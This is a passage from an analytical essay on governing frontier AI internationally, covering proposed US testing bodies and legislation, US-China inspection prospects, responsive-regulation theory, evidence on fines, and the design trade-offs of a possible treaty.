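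Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed a stronger arrangement on July 14. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release to a US-led Frontier AI Standards Body, which would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Developers would take part voluntarily at first, but once the process had proved itself, no one could deploy a frontier model in the United States without going through it. Hassabis modeled the body on FINRA, the industry-funded self-regulator for American brokers, which a federal agency oversees. Bloomberg reported three days later that the White House was reviewing a similar plan that Bessent had helped develop.

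Federal law requires brokers to obey FINRA. A purely voluntary AI body would have no such law behind it, but the compulsory stage would provide one. A condition on deployment might not cover a model that a company used only for its own research, though. Nguyen and colleagues want developers to give evaluators access to such internal models too, and to tie that access to multiyear funding so that a company can't quietly withdraw either one.

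The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a draft bill dated July 22, would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its heaviest duties would fall on developers that, over three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Each of these developers would have to hire an independent verification organization licensed by the Under Secretary and give it access to staff, systems and unredacted records. The verifier would review models the company used internally, as well as others, and report to the company and the government at least every six months.

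Developers would also have to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. A company that broke the bill's transparency rules could owe up to $1 million for each day the violation continued. If it released a model without the required safety report and published nothing for six months, the maximum fine would be about $180 million. That is far more than the $1 million per violation in California's SB 53, but well below the gain from a launch worth $1 billion. The attorney general could also ask a court to order compliance, which would probably worry the company more than the fine.

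International standards could influence American developers through this bill, without a treaty. The bill would require developers to publish how they incorporate "widely-accepted national, international, and industry approaches" into their safety frameworks. If an international body wrote standards that most of the industry came to accept, American companies would have to explain what they had done with them. They would not have to obey the body, but American verifiers would have a common standard to measure them against.

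Since August 2023, China has required many companies to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering a chatbot to the public. Much of the assessment concerns political content, and officials would need different tests to find out whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Still, Chinese regulators and companies are already used to models needing approval before release.

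### Would allies accept an American arbiter?

Nguyen and colleagues expect officials in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to treat an American, industry-funded body as the judge of international standards. They compare its funding to that of the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which were paid by the companies whose securities they rated. FINRA tries to limit this problem by giving public representatives more board seats than industry representatives, but Nguyen and colleagues report continuing worries that the public representatives can also develop conflicts of interest.

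American control raises a separate problem with secrecy. The body would hold unreleased models from every leading developer, so its staff would learn things very valuable to US intelligence agencies, and foreign agencies would have an obvious reason to target them. If the US government classified the most serious findings, an allied regulator might learn that a model had passed without learning why.

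To make the body more acceptable, Nguyen and colleagues propose using money from outside the industry to pay for writing standards, and industry money only for shared testing tools. They also propose reserving seats for allied governments and deciding in advance which findings the body could share. These changes are sensible, but they wouldn't make the body neutral in a dispute between an American developer and a European one.

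Allies' cooperation is most doubtful if the body expects them to accept its rulings. They might be willing to use its test results but keep the final decision for themselves, much as European regulators relied on the FAA's work but made their own decision about the Boeing 737 MAX after the crashes. The EU is especially likely to insist on deciding for itself, because its law already lets it order a model off the market. China would have even less reason than the allies to accept American rulings, so any arrangement that included China would need a different body to make them.

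### What the new Congress can and can't do

Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. They could hold hearings, fund more government testing and pass a law like the FRONTIER Act. Any bill that hasn't become law by then expires, and its supporters would have to reintroduce it. The FRONTIER Act may have a better chance than most bills because its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, is a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democratic representative, published the draft on her website.

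Trump could veto the law, and Democrats would need Republican votes to reach the two-thirds majority in each house that overrides a veto. Ratifying a treaty also takes two-thirds of the senators voting. Congress could instead approve an international agreement by ordinary majorities, as it did when the United States joined the WTO, but Trump would still have to negotiate the agreement and sign the law approving it, and Congress can't make him do either. Congress could build a regulator that an international body might one day work through, but the decision to join such a body rests with Trump, whose term ends in January 2029.

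A more assertive Congress could also make talks with China harder. Analysts interviewed for CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) said that political changes in Washington and new limits on AI chips would both test US-China relations. A law tightening chip controls might please members of both parties and give Beijing another reason to keep inspectors out.

### Why a great power might accept checks

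A government might let inspectors into its own data centers to get them into its rival's. American officials can estimate how many chips China has, but they can't reliably tell what a Chinese developer is training, and Chinese officials have the same problem with secret work in the United States. Bessent said in September that it was "very important" for the two leading AI powers to move from "opaque to more transparency." A dangerous model also threatens both countries wherever a company builds it. Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that a model from San Francisco or Shenzhen could be misused to cause catastrophic harm anywhere.

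The United States and China have both accepted international inspection of their chemical industries. They ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, and inspectors have visited commercial plants in both countries. Neither government trusted the other's promises, and each gave up some privacy to have the other's factories checked. The nuclear powers are exempt from most IAEA safeguards, but this is a weaker comparison because those safeguards were meant to stop other countries from getting the bomb.

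Shared testing rules should be easier to accept than a ceiling on capability. Suppose American developers are six months ahead and both countries require a 30-day review before release. Models from both countries come out a month later, so the six-month lead remains. If both countries instead agree to a ceiling, American developers reach it first and wait while Chinese developers catch up. Trump's objection to slowing down is therefore a serious argument against a ceiling but a weak one against reviews, provided someone can confirm that China is actually carrying out its reviews.

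### Why it might refuse

The need for inspections is also the best reason for the two governments to refuse. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system for the treaty that bans biological weapons. American officials argued that inspectors would be unlikely to catch a cheat, because an illegal program can look like ordinary research, but could expose defense work and companies' secrets. An AI inspector might face the same difficulty. Two training runs can use similar chips and similar amounts of electricity even if one produces a customer service model and the other a cyberweapon, and the code that would reveal the difference is what each developer most wants to protect.

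The country that leads in AI would also have more to lose from inspections. In May, Bessent described the Chinese as "substantially behind us," according to The Sun Daily's *US and China discuss AI guardrails in Beijing talks* (2026). If he is right, inspectors with equal access to both countries' developers would learn more valuable secrets from American developers than from Chinese ones. An American president would have to believe that the inspectors could keep those secrets, and that what they found in China was worth the risk of a leak.

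Military use may be an even bigger obstacle, because neither government is likely to let foreigners examine models that its armed forces or intelligence agencies use. The FRONTIER Act already excludes risks from "lawful activity of the Federal Government" from its definition of catastrophic risk. When Congress wrote the chemical weapons treaty into American law in 1998, it likewise let the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. The United States also adopted a policy of not letting inspectors send samples abroad for analysis. With exceptions like these, a government could join an AI body and open its developers' chatbots to testing, but refuse inspectors access to anything more sensitive.

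A government can also accept outside authority and later disable it, as the United States did to the WTO's appeals court. Washington and Beijing would each have reason to ask whether the other would keep admitting inspectors after an embarrassing finding.

### What would settle the question

Statements from either capital are weak evidence, because China can praise global governance while no international body has power over it, and Trump can oppose regulation in public while Bessent discusses safety checks in private. Actions that require a government to give something up would be stronger evidence, and the table lists some that could happen within a few years.

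| Area | Evidence for acceptance | Evidence for refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Incident warnings | A government reports a serious accident that the other hadn't discovered | A government learns of the other's accident from the press |
| Testing | Each country lets the other's experts, or neutral ones, test a commercial model before release | Talks continue for years without anyone testing anything |
| Military exclusions | Both accept a narrow exclusion and someone independent who can question its use | Governments reclassify leading commercial models as defense projects |
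| National law | Legislators let regulators share confidential findings abroad and admit foreign inspectors | Legislators forbid both |
| Chips | Washington offers chips in return for checks, and Beijing negotiates | Washington tightens controls while Beijing relies on its own chips |

Commercial testing would probably be the most informative of these, since it involves real secrets but not military ones. If the two governments can't arrange it even for a model due for public release a month later, they are very unlikely to let inspectors see the models they never release. Success would show that outsiders can examine a frontier model on terms both governments accept, though it wouldn't prove that either would obey an order to stop.

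Washington and Beijing agreed in September to establish a channel for incident warnings, but they haven't said publicly when they would use it. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December 2026. An agreement there on which incidents require a warning would be a modest step, and easier than any of the steps in the table.

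## How the three routes strengthen or weaken one another

If the US and Chinese governments did let inspectors in, their developers would probably obey for several reasons, and those reasons can conflict. For example, a threat that worries a chief executive may insult safety staff who already think the inspectors have a right to be there.

Hurd argues that most institutions start with coercion or self-interest and gain legitimacy later. Perhaps every modern liberal democracy began with coercion. If Hurd is right, an oversight body could rely on threats and market access at first and hope that developers came to accept its authority. But punishment also breeds resentment, so a body that punished often might never be able to stop relying on punishment.

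### Willing if others have to

Threats can also support willing compliance. The political scientist Margaret Levi, in *Trustworthy Government and Legitimating Beliefs* (2019), calls compliance "quasi-voluntary" when the law requires it but people comply because they trust the government and feel obliged to obey. A government earns that trust by keeping its promises, making decisions fairly, and showing that it can and will punish free riders.

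A developer that is willing to wait six months without being threatened still needs to know that a less scrupulous rival would face a threat. Punishing the rival could therefore strengthen the willing developer's belief in the system, provided the punishment looks fair.

Hurd objects that Levi treats people's interests as fixed, whereas a rule people have internalized can change what they want. Levi's account implies that if enforcement failed, willing developers would soon stop complying once they saw a rival get away with cheating, while Hurd's implies that some would carry on, at least for a while. Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause, which competitors had not matched, fits Levi's account better.

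Levi also distinguishes trust from legitimacy. A government can keep its promises and follow its own procedures while many citizens reject the principles behind its rule. Chinese officials might similarly trust an oversight body's inspectors to run a test correctly but still deny that an American-led body has the right to stop a Chinese launch.

### The enforcement pyramid

A regulator still has to decide when to threaten. In *The Benign Big Gun*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) recommend starting with persuasion and punishing only when it fails. They picture the regulator's options as a pyramid. Advice and discussion form the wide base and should settle most cases. Warnings and fines come higher up, and the narrow top might be the loss of a license. The regulator moves up if a company refuses to cooperate and back down once the company cooperates.

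The pyramid suits companies because their motives are mixed. Ayres and Braithwaite write that executives have "profit-maximizing selves and law-abiding selves," and that either can prevail at different moments. Profit-maximizers will take advantage of a regulator that only persuades, but a regulator that mostly punishes loses the goodwill of people who meant to comply, and its inspectors spend their time in court. Companies also learn from each other how to resist, so the regulator writes more and more detailed rules to close the loopholes they find.

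Severe penalties are still useful as a last resort, because a company that knows about them has more reason to settle early. Braithwaite (2007), in *Responsive Regulation and Taxation*, argues that a tax authority seldom has to use them if people consider it legitimate.

Some of the evidence comes from Braithwaite's fieldwork, in which nursing homes often agreed to expensive improvements even where regulators never prosecuted anyone. Managers said they agreed because the law required it or because the inspector was right about what residents needed. One administrator called another agency's inspectors demoralizing because they "always assume the worst." Managers have a reason to describe themselves as responsible, but the researchers also watched them agree to the changes.

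*Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) models how American industrial plants respond when environmental regulators get tougher on repeat offenders. It estimates that without this escalation, pollution damage would rise by 164 percent if total fines stayed the same. This is good evidence for escalating, but it doesn't show that goodwill matters, since a plant that cared only about money would also respond to rising penalties.

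The pyramid has a serious weakness for frontier AI, because a regulator that starts gently accepts that a determined cheat will get away with it once. That is tolerable in a nursing home, where the inspector can come back next month, but releasing a dangerous AI model even once could put it beyond anyone's control.

An international body would also have few penalties of its own. John Braithwaite's *Responsive regulation* describes a "pyramid of networked escalation," in which a weak regulator recruits more partners at each level. An AI oversight body might first recruit a company's auditors, then its insurers and cloud providers, and finally other governments.

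Some proposals would put sabotage or air strikes at the top of the enforcement pyramid. Braithwaite (2014), in *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory*, concedes that a violent last resort can make the whole pyramid fail. He cites research by Erica Chenoweth and colleagues, who found that nonviolent resistance to governments was twice as likely to succeed as armed struggle. Protesters are very different from regulators, but the loss of inspections in Iran after the bombing also suggests that violence can undermine enforcement.

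### Fines at day-care centers

The best-known evidence that a penalty can backfire comes from *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), which studied ten private day-care centers in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. The centers closed at 4 p.m., and when parents came late, a teacher had to stay with their children. After four weeks of observation, the researchers introduced a fine at six randomly chosen centers. Parents who were at least ten minutes late had to pay 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child. The researchers removed the fine at the start of week 17.

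The table shows the average number of late pickups per center each week, calculated from the figures for individual centers.

| Period | Six centers with the fine | Four centers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Weeks 5–16, during the fine | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| Weeks 17–20, after the fine | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled at the centers with the fine and stayed high after it ended. The title suggests one explanation, that parents stopped feeling guilty and began to treat the extra time as a service they could buy. Gneezy and Rustichini also offer another. The contract had never specified what would happen to late parents, who may have worried that a center would eventually expel their child. The small fine gave them reason to think nothing worse would follow. Parents tested this over a few weeks, found they were right, and had no reason to change their minds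 when the fine ended.

If the second explanation is correct, the fine mostly reduced fear. The study would then be a reason to avoid small, definite penalties, but it would provide little evidence about whether punishment destroys people's sense of obligation.

Later experiments suggest the effect depends on who is paying. Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2019), in *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*, paid people in advance to do a task. Anyone who failed to do it left a partner with extra work. When those who failed had to compensate the partner, average performance did not change, because selfish people became more reliable and considerate people less so. When the money went to the experimenter instead, considerate people complied more, apparently because they no longer felt they were buying their way out. *Fee vs Fine* found a similar split in an experiment where participants could take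 money. A fine made some take more and others stop, with no significant effect overall.

The effect did not appear in an online survey about a similar day-care problem, where respondents said a fine would make them less likely to be late. The Haifa study is stronger evidence because it measured what parents actually did, but it covered only ten centers and one very small fine.

### From parents to companies and states

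Norway is a closer comparison, because hospitals there fined public bodies. Patients who are ready to leave a hospital sometimes have to stay because their municipality has no care for them. From 1999 hospitals could charge the municipality, but the fee was low, started only on the tenth day, and often went uncollected. *Does monetary punishment crowd out pro-social motivation?* (Holmås and colleagues, 2010) found that these delays fell when care providers moved out of the area of a hospital that used fines.

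In 2012 the government introduced a fee of 4,000 kroner a day, roughly $700 at the time, starting on the first day. *Using Fees to Reduce Bed-Blocking* (Kverndokk and Melberg, 2016) reports that the number of days patients spent waiting fell by 58 percent in a year. The government had also moved 560 million kroner from hospital budgets to municipalities to pay for care, so the fee doesn't explain the whole drop. Still, the two results suggest that a small, irregular fine can do harm where a large, predictable one works, especially if the regulator also helps people comply.

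A frontier developer's executives already compare costs and benefits, so a fine is unlikely to worsen their motives. Their staff are more like the considerate participants in the laboratory experiments. An engineer who thinks a model is dangerous won't change that opinion because the company might be fined, but may volunteer less information to inspectors who treat everyone as a suspect.

There is much less evidence about states. WTO retaliation resembles a price, and the EU accepted retaliatory tariffs for years to keep its ban on hormone-treated beef. But the ban was already popular in Europe, so the tariffs may have done nothing to weaken the EU's sense of obligation.

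### A refused inspection

A hypothetical developer plans to release a new model in eight weeks. Its host state has joined a treaty like the one proposed in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025). Under the treaty, a network of national AI safety institutes oversees audits of large models and can pause development. The network asks to send inspectors for a week.

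At this point habit and belief could be enough to make the company defer. If it has been inspected before, its staff know what to do, and somebody would have to argue for refusing. The company also wants the certificate that lets it sell abroad. Opening with a threat would add little, since the executives already know about the penalties, and it might antagonize the staff who show the inspectors around.

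The executives object that inspectors would learn how the company trains its models. They may be sincere, and the network can easily test this by offering to run its checks on the company's own computers and take away only the scores. A company worried about its secrets has good reason to accept, but one hiding a bad result will probably find another objection.

Whether self-interest leads a company to defer depends on whether it can launch while the argument continues. Scholefield and colleagues describe a disagreement over the burden of proof. Righetti assumes that policymakers will need evidence that a model is dangerous, while Miotti and Wasil want developers to provide evidence that it is safe. If the regulator must show danger, a company benefits from refusing an inspection, because refusal keeps the regulator from getting its evidence. If the company must show safety, it can't launch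 until it has passed the inspection, so it loses sales every week the argument continues.

The developer appeals. It gains nothing by dragging out the case because the launch is on hold. After 30 days, three judges rule that the inspectors may see all the safety tests but none of the training code. The executives have lost on the main point, but they can accept the result more easily if they believe the judges would have treated a competitor the same way. Fear does only harm here if the judges are the ones who are afraid, for example because a government can block their reappointment.

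If the company still refuses, the network asks the host state's regulator to order it to grant access. The executives may respect a national order more than an international one, and defying it could end in prosecution. The government may be reluctant, because it would be disciplining one of its most valuable companies. It will find this easier if it has seen the other great power do the same, which is Levi's condition applied to states. But the first government to act will not have that reassurance.

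Now the company launches without the inspection and earns an extra $100 million a week. If the regulator fines it $70 million a week, the company can pay and keep the other $30 million, much as parents in Haifa paid to come late. Even a fine that starts at $10 million and doubles every week might not prevent the launch. The company could keep the uninspected model in use for four weeks, pay $150 million in fines out of the extra $400 million it earned, and withdraw the model before the fifth fine of $160 million.

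The regulator would have to act near the top of the pyramid on the first day, by suspending the company's license and ordering cloud providers to stop running the model. It could promise to lift the suspension once the inspectors had finished and found no serious danger. The company would then have something to gain by cooperating, even after breaking the law.

The suspension is unpopular at home, and the government considers leaving the treaty. Other members could threaten sanctions, but if the host state is the United States or China, it can retaliate. It has more to lose from giving up the treaty's benefits, including its inspectors' access to the other power's data centers. Its other developers may also lobby against withdrawal, because they have paid to follow the rules and don't want to help a competitor that broke them.

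Belief in an oversight body's authority could also keep a government from leaving it. In 1994 Japan opposed UN sanctions on North Korea, which would have required it to stop Koreans in Japan from sending home between $600 million and $1.8 billion a year. It still announced that it would obey whatever the Security Council decided. Hurd takes this as a strong sign that Japan accepted the Council's authority, but allows that Japan may have been hoping for a permanent seat. The Council didn't impose the sanctions that year, so Japan never had to carry them out.

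### Where the design choices conflict

Negotiators can't make every choice in a way that helps all three routes. The table sets out the main conflicts.

| Design choice | What it helps | What it harms |
|---|---|---|
| Heavier penalties | Fear, because cheating costs more | Self-interest, because honest members risk more from mistakes, and belief if the penalty looks excessive |
| Secret inspection data | Self-interest, because companies keep their trade secrets | Belief, because outsiders can't check whether inspectors treat everyone alike |
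| A government veto over judges | Self-interest of powerful states, which risk less by joining | Belief in a neutral court, and fear if the court has too few judges to confirm a penalty |
| Extra votes for the United States and China | Self-interest of both, and fear if they use their power to enforce decisions | Belief in countries with less say |
| High minimum coverage before the treaty starts | Self-interest, because the rules bind members' rivals too | Fear and belief, because the body can't punish anyone or build a record of fairness until then |
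| Easy exit | Self-interest, because joining is less of a risk | Fear, because a government can leave to protect its developer |

Heavier penalties cause the least trouble when inspectors rarely make mistakes, as the earlier conditions for deterrence and joining showed. Heavier penalties can also drive work out of sight. Gomes argues that restrictions push AI use into places that nobody can audit unless people have an approved alternative, such as subsidized computing on monitored cloud services. The same government could both offer that benefit and threaten the penalty.

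Secrecy is harder to deal with, because quasi-voluntary compliance depends on proof that rivals are complying. The body could publish the date and result of every inspection while keeping the technical details confidential. That would show a Chinese developer that its American competitors had also been inspected, but not how thoroughly. Experts from both countries could examine the confidential records, but that would give more people access to the secrets.

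The body could separate votes on rules from decisions about particular developers. The United States and China might reasonably want extra votes on where to set a training threshold, since they would bear most of the burden. Extra votes on whether a particular developer had broken the rules would be much harder to defend, especially if the developer was their own. Independent judges could decide those cases instead. A great power might worry that the judges would be hostile, so the treaty could let each side reject a few candidates, but not all.

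If a treaty takes effect only after enough countries join, the last ones needed gain bargaining power. The Kyoto Protocol required ratification by countries that accounted for 55 percent of industrialized countries' 1990 emissions, so without the United States it could not take effect unless Russia ratified it, and Russia could ask for concessions. An AI treaty that required ratification by both the United States and China would give each of them that power, but without that requirement neither could be sure that the rules would bind the other. Joint inspections of a few commercial models before the treaty took effect would at least let the inspectors start building a reputation.

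The terms of exit involve a similar trade-off. The NPT lets a member leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. Training a frontier model may take longer than that, so under an AI treaty with the same terms, a government could give notice when a training run began and be free of inspectors before it ended. A year's notice would probably cover the run, but it would make a cautious government less willing to sign.
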